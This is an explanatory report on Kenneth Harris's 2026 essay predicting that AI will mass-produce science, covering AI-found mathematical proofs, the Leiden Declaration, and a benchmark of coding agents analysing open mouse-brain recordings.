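# Kenneth Harris's argument that AI will mass-produce science

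## Kenneth Harris's essay and what it claims

In July 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published the essay *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon produce good research quickly and cheaply for anyone who asks, much as mills came to produce good cloth. He expects this to help the people who use science, such as patients and the general public, and to upend the working lives of scientists. He uses the term "mass-produced science" to mean "new analyses, new figures and new conclusions" rather than summaries of what researchers already know.

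Harris is professor of quantitative neuroscience at University College London. According to The Transmitter's profile *Kenneth Harris*, he studied mathematics at Cambridge before taking a doctorate in neural computation, and he now runs the Cortical Processing Laboratory with Matteo Carandini. The laboratory studies how large groups of neurons in the visual system work together and how their activity leads an animal to a decision about what it sees. This work produces enormous recordings and depends heavily on statistics, so Harris has spent his career doing the kind of data analysis that he now writes about AI doing.

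Harris also belongs to the consortium behind one of his examples, an AI tool from the International Brain Laboratory, which studies how the brain makes decisions. The consortium comprises 22 independent academic labs in six countries, according to *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025) by the Simons Foundation, which funds it, and its researchers have recorded half a million neurons in mice. The International Brain Laboratory lists Harris as a member. Academia Europaea's profile *Kenneth Harris* lists him, under 2016, as a member of the consortium's executive board and chair of its Data Architecture Working Group, so he has probably helped decide how it stores and shares its data. He mentions none of this in the essay. His involvement hardly discredits the example, since few people can know those recordings better. But his claim that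 the tool already lets scientists draw unpublished conclusions "in a matter of minutes" is an insider's description of his own consortium's product, and he cites no test of it.

### Models, agents, tests and reviewers

Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, a guide for science journalists, warns that the term "AI" covers diverse technologies with different strengths and weaknesses. Harris's argument is mostly about language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and further training enables it to answer questions, write computer code and work through problems. Scientists also use specialised models, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, examined 15 million exchanges with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised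 models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. They found that the two kinds complement each other. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and help with manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, data and classifications within a field.

An AI agent is a language model that can run code, open files and use tools over many steps to finish a task. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, works mainly by writing a program, running it, reading the result or the error message, and deciding what to do next. The listing *int-brain-lab repositories* on Good First Issue, a site that indexes open software projects, describes the International Brain Laboratory's tool as a way to analyse the consortium's data with a coding agent. To find out whether neurons in some brain area respond to light, an agent can download the recordings and count the neurons that do, whereas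 a language model with no tools can only draw on what it picked up from the literature.

Most scientists do not yet seem to use AI to produce finished research on request. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Message counts probably understate the use of AI to produce finished research, since one message to an agent can start hours of work. Still, the change Harris describes had only partly happened.

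Harris also assumes that his readers know about hypothesis tests, the usual tool scientists use to decide whether a result is real. Suppose a researcher records one neuron in a mouse over 200 trials, with a light flashing in half of them in random order, and the neuron fires a little more often when the light flashes. That could be luck, so the researcher starts from the null hypothesis that the flash makes no difference. If so, the labels "flash" and "no flash" are arbitrary, and shuffling them among the trials should fairly often produce a difference as big as the real one. The researcher shuffles them 1,000 times, and only 12 of the shuffles give a difference that large. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, is then about 0.012. People often confuse it with the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By custom, many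 fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

The calculation is reliable only if the experiment is set up well. If the light had come on only in the second half of the session, and the neuron's firing had gradually risen for an unrelated reason, the same shuffling would have given a tiny p-value and a wrong answer. Statisticians call it a nonsense correlation when two things seem related only because both drift over time. Harris gave a talk called "Nonsense correlations in neuroscience" in February 2025, according to the University of Oxford's speaker page *Kenneth Harris*, so his interest in false findings predates the essay. A p-value also loses its meaning when an analyst tries many tests and reports only the ones that worked. This is called p-hacking, and an AI agent could do a great deal of it because it doesn't tire.

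After the analysis, researchers submit a manuscript to a journal. In peer review, the journal's editor sends it to a few other researchers in the field, who criticise it and advise whether to publish. Reviewers mostly read the text and figures, and rarely rerun the analysis. Many authors also post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read online before any reviewer has approved it.

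### The argument in order

Harris begins by arguing that mass-produced goods can be high quality, using clothes as his example. The fabric in people's favourite garments came from factories, he writes, and hand-weaving would not have made those garments nicer. He then applies the argument to research, claiming that AI will produce high-quality science at low cost.

Harris immediately adds that AI will produce poor science in even greater quantities. This forecast is easier to believe than the first, because something like it was already happening before he wrote. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, described a flood of low-quality papers based on large health datasets, including the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They blamed open data, machine-learning workflows, greater computing power and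 generative AI, which together had removed most of what used to slow a manuscript down. They use "mass-produced" as an insult, while Harris means it more as a promise, but the ingredients are nearly the same in both accounts.

Harris says a key challenge is telling good work from bad, and he later calls reliability the biggest challenge. He argues that if people can find the reliable and important results, both the quantity and the quality of science will be higher than ever before, and the public will benefit. Scientists face disruption in the laboratory and in how they publish, how institutions fund and promote them, and which of their jobs exist at all.

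Harris takes pure mathematics as a preview, citing an OpenAI model's solution of an 80-year-old conjecture, which the company announced on 20 May. He then turns to neuroscience, where institutions have released large datasets that researchers could use to answer many more questions than anyone has tried to. He thinks it will soon be easier to have an agent compute the answer to a factual question from open data than to search for it in the literature. Agents might also combine tens or hundreds of datasets, a job that now takes too much human effort to be practical.

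Harris then turns to reliability. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but experimental science has no equivalent. It has a century-old set of precautions, such as randomised experiments and preregistration (recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results), which Harris concedes researchers often skip. He suggests borrowing an approach from machine-learning competitions, in which organisers would release one dataset for everyone to explore with AI and keep another private to test the resulting hypotheses.

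### Five jobs for people, and when they end

Having described what AI will do, Harris asks which roles remain for human scientists and for how long. He names five.

| Role | What people do | When he thinks it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Decide which questions are interesting and where resources go | When AI is better than humans at knowing which scientific questions humans want answered |
| Conceptual refinement | Turn a vague, intuitive question into one that data can answer | When AI surpasses humans at this kind of reasoning |
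| Experiments | Do the physical work, above all in studies of animal behaviour | When robots are better than humans at physical experimentation, which "currently seems many years away" |
| Validation | Confirm that the statistics support the conclusions an author puts into words | When readers trust AI more than other humans to separate truth from hype |
| Filtration | Judge which research is good and important enough to read | When readers trust AI more than humans to guide them to what they want to read |

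Each of the five has an end point, though Harris gives rough timing only for experiments. The end points for direction, conceptual refinement and experiments come when machines become more capable than people. Those for validation and filtration come when readers change their minds about whom to trust. Readers might hand the checking over to AI before it deserves their trust, because it is fast and free, or they might keep preferring human reviewers long after those reviewers have become the weaker judges. Harris leans towards thinking AI will earn that trust. He points out that agents have time to go through the data and code behind every claim, and may become more rigorous than human peer review. He adds that authors, who share the job of validation today, have an incentive to claim as much as they can.

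Harris writes that filtration may be the first part of the current system to "break", because papers already appear faster than anyone can read them and AI is adding more.

Harris does not think his list of five human roles is complete. He thinks the main roles will most likely be ones that nobody has a word for yet. For example, cheap research might produce treatments for diseases too rare to have attracted much investment, and someone would have to understand what those patients and their families need most. He says this "might always require a human touch". This job, which is not among his five, is the only one in the essay that he allows could be permanently human.

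### How sure he is

The summary printed above the essay is more cautious than the essay itself. According to the summary, AI "may soon enable" high-quality science at great speed, and the effects on the public are "likely" to be positive. In the body, Harris writes that "we will soon enter a world" where this happens and that the effects on the public "will be positive". He is just as definite that poor research will multiply, that scientists face disruption on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that some current jobs will vanish. He is slightly less certain about how scientists publish and how institutions evaluate and fund them, which he says will "likely" change completely.

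Harris makes many of his other claims tentatively. He sees "a real possibility" that AI will overtake every human at pure mathematics within a few years. Combining many datasets "might" yield new types of conclusions. Experimental scientists "might" enjoy a boom before automation reaches them, as hand-loom weavers did after machines took over spinning. He does not forecast the timing, offering only "30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks".

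Harris's most important condition is "if we can solve that problem", meaning the problem of telling reliable results from unreliable ones. He attaches it to the claim that science will improve in both quantity and quality, but doesn't repeat it in the next sentence, where he announces the benefit to the public. Read charitably, the condition applies there too. Without it the claim is hard to defend, because a patient who cannot tell a sound analysis from an unsound one gains little from having a thousand of each. Yet Harris says only that his own remedy, the split between public and private data, "might work", so his confident prediction depends on one of the most tentative parts of the essay. Some evidence suggests that he has identified the right difficulty. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, along with a growing backlog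 of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking what AI produces.

The word "science" in his title also covers less than it might seem to. Nearly everything Harris expects AI to make cheap is either analysis of existing data or the reviewing and sorting of papers. He gives new measurements only one paragraph, where he says experiments will need human hands for many years, so he does not forecast mass-produced experiments in the near term. An agent can answer many questions about existing recordings of mice making choices, but it can't answer questions about a brain area that nobody has recorded.

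In a note at the end of the essay, Harris discloses that he used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a language model, for research, discussion and editorial suggestions before submission, and states that all the final text is his own. This is fairly close to the everyday reading and writing help that Liao and colleagues found to be the most common use among academics.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Harris by early December 2026. Other writers in the magazine have covered related topics, and The Transmitter's topic page *LLMs* lists one essay that is in tension with his, "AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together". Its summary credits the brain's first foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) to areas of neuroscience that did the slow work of agreeing on data standards, and adds that AI cannot do that work for the field. Harris takes standard formats as given.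 He hopes that integrating data will become easy because he expects agents to remove the effort that researchers must still spend on understanding each new dataset.

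## Mathematics as the first case

Harris treats a result that OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 as a preview of mass-produced science. One of the company's unreleased models had settled a question about points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The model disproved the 80-year-old conjecture that Harris says it "solved", and some mathematicians who studied the proof thought the feat was easier to explain because it was a disproof.

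### Erdős's question and the new answer

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point inside it has four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

A grid can have many more unit pairs if the unit is longer than the gap between neighbouring points. If the gap is 1, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Each step comes in eight versions, since one can swap the two numbers and go left or right, up or down. Every point far enough from the edge therefore has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the whole grid until √65 becomes 1 gives each of those points 16 unit neighbours instead of 4. A grid of 100 by 100 points has 19,800 unit pairs before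 the rescaling and 72,144 after it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) works through a smaller case with √5 as the unit, where 529 points have 1,848 unit pairs.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, the next prime of that kind, gives 1,105 and 32 neighbours. Each further prime of that kind doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the step, so the grid has to be larger. Erdős balanced the two effects and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, c/log log n shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that the maximum for any arrangement is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved an upper bound of O(n^(4/3)),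 meaning at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since.

OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Because δ does not shrink toward zero as n grows, the conjecture is false. The original proof gave no value for δ. Nine mathematicians then wrote a shorter version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Emmerich reached 0.0152 by choosing better values for Sawin's parameters and cites reports of more than 0.036 by June. According to the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent*, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped with several of these improvements. The table also gives Sawin's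 estimate that this method cannot raise the full exponent, 1 + δ, above about 1.243.

The gain is tiny for any n one can picture. If n is 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, n^0.014 is only about 25. Erdős's grid still does far better at that size, because it is large enough to use a distance built from 44 suitable primes, which gives each point about 70 trillion unit neighbours. By rough arithmetic, Sawin's guarantee exceeds what the grid achieves only when n has more than 10²¹ digits. The theorem is about what happens in the limit, and it is interesting because nearly everyone had believed the opposite.

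### How richer numbers replace the grid

The new construction is easier to follow if each point of the plane stands for a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, as in the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). The points of a square grid are then the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers for which a and b are integers.

Some ordinary primes can be factored in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of length √65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Two choices for each of the two primes give four products, and rotating these by multiples of 90° gives all 16 steps. Erdős created more choices by using more primes.

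The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field contains the ordinary fractions, a root of some polynomial equation (√5, for example), and every number that arithmetic can make from them. Its degree measures how much bigger it is than the fractions. In Alon and colleagues' example, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors in a field of degree 2f. The number of ways to choose one factor from each pair grows exponentially as the degree increases.

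In most number fields, however, the factors are "ideals", which behave like numbers under multiplication but needn't correspond to any actual number. The ideals fall into a limited number of classes. If there are many more combinations than classes, many combinations must share a class, and comparing those with one another produces actual numbers of length exactly 1, which are the unit steps. The argument fails if the number of classes grows as fast as the number of combinations. Golod and Shafarevich had shown decades earlier how to build an infinite tower of ever-larger fields in which the number of classes grows slowly enough, and number theorists also knew how to make chosen primes split in every field of the tower.

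A field of degree 2f gives a grid in 2f dimensions, which one can view as f separate complex planes. To get back to two dimensions, the proof takes all the grid points inside a box and records where they land in one of these planes. It uses a special type of field in which a step of length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them, so enough of the steps stay inside the box. Erdős's grid is the simplest case, with f equal to 1.

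Sawin explains why experts had little reason to try this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to fix some other field and let the box grow, but this gives the same bound for every field. That calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of growing fields would help.

### What the mathematicians concluded

Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew this part of number theory. In the comments that Alon and colleagues published with their version, Litt writes that it did not take him long to convince himself it was correct. Harris is right that mathematicians found the work publishable in top journals. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal.

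Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and felt relieved the next morning when he learned it was a disproof. He reasoned that a machine could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this disproof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try fields of increasing degree. He thinks the full list would be fairly short. Still, he bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve problems harder to explain away.

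Bloom says that to find the construction, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth the effort, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge. He gives "a moderated yes" to whether the result taught mathematicians anything, since it revealed an unexpected role for number theory but brought no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and told them to look for one.

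Litt calls this the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. He suspects that more famous problems have short solutions that people missed because they held the wrong belief or because the tools came from another specialty. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit for originality, and Tsimerman warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. His own experience supports the warning, since he had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found the idea too "scary" to pursue.

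Bloom's reading may matter more than Shankar's for Harris's argument. Mass-produced science requires patience and wide knowledge, plentiful enough to use on questions that no expert would get round to, rather than a machine that thinks of things no human could. The unit distance proof is good evidence that AI can supply both. The ability does not seem limited to one company's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access, and after 15 rounds of exploration they had a draft with the same central structure as the original proof. But the team already knew that a counterexample existed, so it knew the problem was within reach.

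### Why Erdős problems suit AI

As Wood points out, a single triumph also leaves out the failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives some of the missing numbers. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That success rate, under 3 per cent, is quite good for a machine that can try every problem, though it would be very poor for a student with a week to spend on each.

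According to the article, these problems suit AI for several reasons. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best, and they range from minor puzzles to deep questions. Bloom had also collected them from more than 1,000 papers on one website and worked out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones, so a company could use the site as a ready-made test. Much of science has no such list, and somebody has to gather and clarify the problems before an agent can start.

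Until the unit distance result, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and students using public models. This resembles the research on request, available to anyone, that Harris describes, and it has the faults he predicts. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced a solution to one problem, then learned within hours that Erdős had settled it in 1977. They solved another within days. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the models' output and relies on others to check it. Bloom reports a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and which no human has read.

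### Learning from proofs that a computer can check

Harris's reason for expecting further progress, as he gives it in The Transmitter, is that computers can check mathematical proofs. AI can therefore learn mathematics by reinforcement learning, without being limited by what humans have written. In reinforcement learning a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so as to score better. With formal proofs it works like this:

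1. The developers give the model a statement in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.
2. The model writes many different attempts at a proof, perhaps a thousand.
3. A checking program goes through each attempt and accepts or rejects it. Most fail.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices made in accepted proofs become more likely and those in rejected ones less likely.
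5. The improved model tries again, and now succeeds at some statements that had defeated it, which gives it something new to learn from.

Nobody needs to have proved any of the statements beforehand, so human skill doesn't obviously limit what the model can learn. Some chess programs learned in much the same way, by playing against themselves and keeping what won. But if all thousand attempts fail, the model learns nothing, so the developers need a supply of problems slightly harder than those it can already solve. A checker also tests only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is interesting.

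The argument is sound, but the result Harris cites is a poor example of it. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and people checked it. The announcement does not explain how the model was trained, so it is unclear whether formal proof played a part. Kim Morrison later posed the full theorem as a challenge for formal provers in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*.

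OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives a more direct view of a model learning. It describes the company's attempt in February to solve ten research-level problems. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, tested a model during its training. The model solved two of the problems at first and, as training continued, at least three more in the company's judgment. This is the kind of improvement Harris expects. But OpenAI also believed at first that its proof of another problem was correct, and changed its mind after outside experts examined it. A training procedure that made the same mistake would reward a model for a convincing error. Formal checking is the obvious protection against this, but experimental science lacks it.

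### From May to December 2026

By December 2026 there was much stronger evidence for Harris's forecast about pure mathematics than he had when he made it.

OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if no single line's removal would split a network of dots and lines, some set of loops covers every line exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the proof as short and mostly a combination of methods that people had already tried. OpenAI published the prompt, which told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects more "hard" problems to have "easy" solutions of this kind, partly because a reputation for difficulty discourages people from trying them. In August remarks copied on the web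 page *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Gowers was still looking for an explanation of why the most notable results from language models tended to be examples or counterexamples.

In September OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, with a formal proof in Lean, so this too is a kind of counterexample. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The work took about 88 hours, as many as 10,000 agents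 at once and millions of dollars of computing. Mathematics at this level is not yet available at the "low cost" Harris describes, or to "anyone asking", because the model was not public.

The Riemann hypothesis does not fit Gowers's pattern. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. A proof must rule out infinitely many possible exceptions. Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, had failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in the year but had found a new result about the zeros. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the company, released a proof that he and Claude had found together.

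*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist and reports that his note on the proof gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. In the note, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, carrying over a method that already worked for a simpler related problem. He also says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version came to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the formal proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean.

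The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people built the files and got identical output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the steps. This strongly supports Harris's point about automatic checking. However, the people who checked the unit distance proof by reading it could soon explain, simplify and improve it. By Maier's account two days after the Riemann proof's release, nobody could explain that proof from end to end. Alpöge expects its argument to become much simpler and plans a proper write-up.

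Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains the problem through two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their signs, but for large tables there are quick ways to compute the determinant and none for the permanent. The theorem confirms that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. It does not settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick solution. Zhang reports in a Chinese news article, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), that both proofs come with formal versions and that they share some ideas but differ at key points. Zhang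 also relays Tom Gur of Cambridge's remark to *New Scientist* that the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques. This is much closer to what Gowers had said would disturb him.

P versus NP itself remains unsolved, and Zhang also reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford said solving it will still take new mathematical methods. According to The Pioneer, in September OpenAI had its model try to solve all six Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved, and it announced a solution to only one.

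Harris's forecast looks cautious on solving stated problems, and his comparison of pure mathematicians with the hand spinners whom machines displaced is easier to take seriously than it was in July. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". But mathematics involves more than solving problems, unlike chess, where a program only has to win. Gowers notes that mathematicians also build theories, formulate definitions and ask questions. He guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at those too, but nearly all the results of 2026 answer questions people had already asked. Wouter van Doorn, a hobbyist who works in customer service and posts often on Bloom's site, says AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his finished proofs are simpler and easier to read.

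### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Many mathematicians had begun to worry before the largest of these results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities wrote it, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Leiden Declaration* (2026). The declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,443 names.

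The declaration accepts that AI can be a valuable tool, according to the Lorentz Center in Leiden, but holds mathematicians responsible for whether their work is correct and original and for how they interpret it. It asks them to disclose clearly how they used AI, but does not call for a ban. The Next Web reports that the declaration calls on mathematicians to set their own standards without waiting for governments. It asks policymakers for more public oversight of the AI industry and for investment in public computing, so that researchers need not depend on companies' private systems. It also tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype", arguing that companies have a strong commercial reason to overstate what their products can do.

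That warning has proved a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics, but the commercial incentive is real and the concern about credit has held up much better. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, and they kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Wood had raised a subtler form of the problem in May. The unit distance proof drew on closely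 related ideas without properly citing the earlier papers. A human author who did that would probably not have known of the papers, but a language model has in some sense read them all.

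## How AI agents reuse open brain data

Neuroscience has a large and growing stock of recordings that anyone can download, though it has no equivalent of Bloom's list of problems. Harris points out in The Transmitter that funders have pushed researchers for years to share their data. Most researchers have complied, yet few people use what they share. He expects agents to change that by doing the work of understanding each dataset, and to note its flaws as they go.

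Zhang and Branson (2026) tested this part of Harris's argument directly in *Neurodata Without Boredom*. They gave two coding agents the data, code and published paper from each of eight mouse studies and checked, one decision at a time, whether the agents had understood them. One of the studies used the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, so the results bear closely on Harris's own example.

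### Why the recordings don't fit together

Two laboratories can both publish recordings from the visual cortex of mice but produce different kinds of data. One may use a Neuropixels probe, a thin needle with hundreds of contacts that pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Software then sorts the spikes into "units", each of which is supposed to be one neuron, but some are noise or a blend of several cells. The other laboratory may use calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons genetically engineered to glow when they are active. These films show slow changes in brightness rather than single spikes. The Allen Institute in Seattle made one of its datasets with two microscopes, one taking about 31 frames a second and the other about 11. At 11 frames a second, each frame lasts about 90 milliseconds, so the film can't show whether a neuron reacted 50 or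 80 milliseconds after a flash.

What the mice were doing also differed across the eight studies. In some, they made decisions with their heads held still, while in others they ran along a virtual corridor or moved freely. Most researchers divide a session into trials, but one team that followed the same cells in the developing brain had none, so anyone comparing its data with the rest has to invent some.

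Neuroscientists have worked harder on file formats than on any other part of the problem. Their main shared format, Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), specifies where in a file the spikes, the images and the list of trials should go, but it can't specify what every laboratory's variables mean. For example, an NWB file has a standard table of trials, to which each laboratory adds its own columns, with names such as "trial_instruction" or "trial_outcome". Zhang and Branson think this is unavoidable, because a format flexible enough for every experiment will be ambiguous, and few laboratories can keep up the documentation that would remove the ambiguity.

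Good documentation does help people reuse data. Philippa Johnson, a postdoctoral researcher who reuses the International Brain Laboratory's data, says in Universiteit Leiden's *For the first time, scientists map brain activity* (2025) that she can really understand them because the consortium documents everything in such detail, which is unusual for another laboratory's data. Johnson works for Anne Urai, who took part in the project, so she can also ask Urai questions.

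### What there is to reuse

The International Brain Laboratory spent seven years mapping activity in 279 regions of the mouse brain. Every mouse did the same task, turning a small wheel to show whether a pattern had appeared on its left or its right. Neuromatch's *Guide to choosing a Neurons dataset* lists 699 probe insertions, and the laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* reports 75,708 "good units". The Simons Foundation gives a figure of half a million neurons, which presumably includes units that failed the quality checks. The difference matters when an agent uses the data to count neurons.

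The Allen Institute's imaging data in the benchmark come from mice that watched a series of flashing images. The institute also has an AI tool, but it is for a different dataset, the atlas of brain cell types. According to the institute's *Introducing the ABC Atlas AI Assistant!*, a user describes a view in plain language and the assistant finds the data and applies the filters and colours. The assistant makes an existing viewer easier to use, but it does not mass-produce science.

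Many smaller laboratories put their recordings in the DANDI Archive, which requires NWB files for recordings of this kind, according to *A comparison of neuroelectrophysiology databases*. The most recent figure for the archive's size is Harris's, from July 2026, of more than 1,000 datasets. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, published that April, gives more than 800 datasets, about 12,000 subjects from 21 species and some 885 terabytes. In 2023 the archive held nearly 500 terabytes from six species, according to *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem*. The International Brain Laboratory's copy of its map takes up 49.7 terabytes there.

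Total downloads from DANDI passed 8 petabytes in 2025, about nine times what the archive holds. Harris may still be right that reuse has been limited, because a group that copies the whole archive once to train a model adds more to the total than hundreds of researchers who each download one file to answer a question.

Researchers had already started using language models to help people reuse open brain data. Magland, Ly and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, built a chat assistant for exploring the archive and a program that writes a notebook of explanation and working code to introduce a given dataset. They tested the notebook program on 12 datasets. Specialists found the notebooks generally accurate and rated most of them highly. But an introductory notebook only has to open the data correctly and plot something sensible, which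 is easier than reaching a conclusion.

### One question, step by step

Harris gives the example of asking whether neurons in a particular brain area respond to visual stimuli. A user might ask this about the secondary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements. The consortium's tool, the IBL AI Agent, relies on a coding agent such as Codex to write and run the analysis.

To find the right sessions, the agent can use ONE, the International Brain Laboratory's software for searching and loading its data, to list every session in which a probe passed through the area. It then loads the spike times and the table of trials. Errors in these steps can go unnoticed. An example in the laboratory's documentation produces a warning that some files exist in more than one revision, so two agents could load different versions. An agent may also overlook most of the data. On one dataset in Zhang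 and Branson's benchmark, all three runs of the newer Codex found only 12 of the 44 sessions, an omission that is hard to notice because the resulting answer looks much like one based on all the data.

Next, the agent chooses neurons. It should keep only the units that pass the quality checks. With the consortium's data, Claude Code kept 6.7 to 8.2 times as many neurons as it should have in all three runs. Codex got this right every time, but when Zhang and Branson repeated the test with a newer version of Codex, two of the three runs kept nearly 600,000 units instead of about 72,000. The agents had probably skipped the quality filter.

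Keeping too few neurons can be worse. On recordings from the visual cortex, the older Codex discarded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in every run because they didn't distinguish well enough between the things the mouse saw. If an agent did that before testing whether neurons respond to visual stimuli, it would almost certainly find that they do.

The agent then lines up the spikes with the stimuli. It might count each neuron's spikes in the 200 milliseconds before the pattern appears and the 200 milliseconds after. If the second window is much longer, it will include the mouse starting to turn the wheel, and a neuron that fires with the movement will seem to respond to the pattern. One Claude Code run on the Allen data averaged activity over 750 milliseconds, which covers an entire image and the grey screen after it, and so lost most of the detail about when neurons fired.

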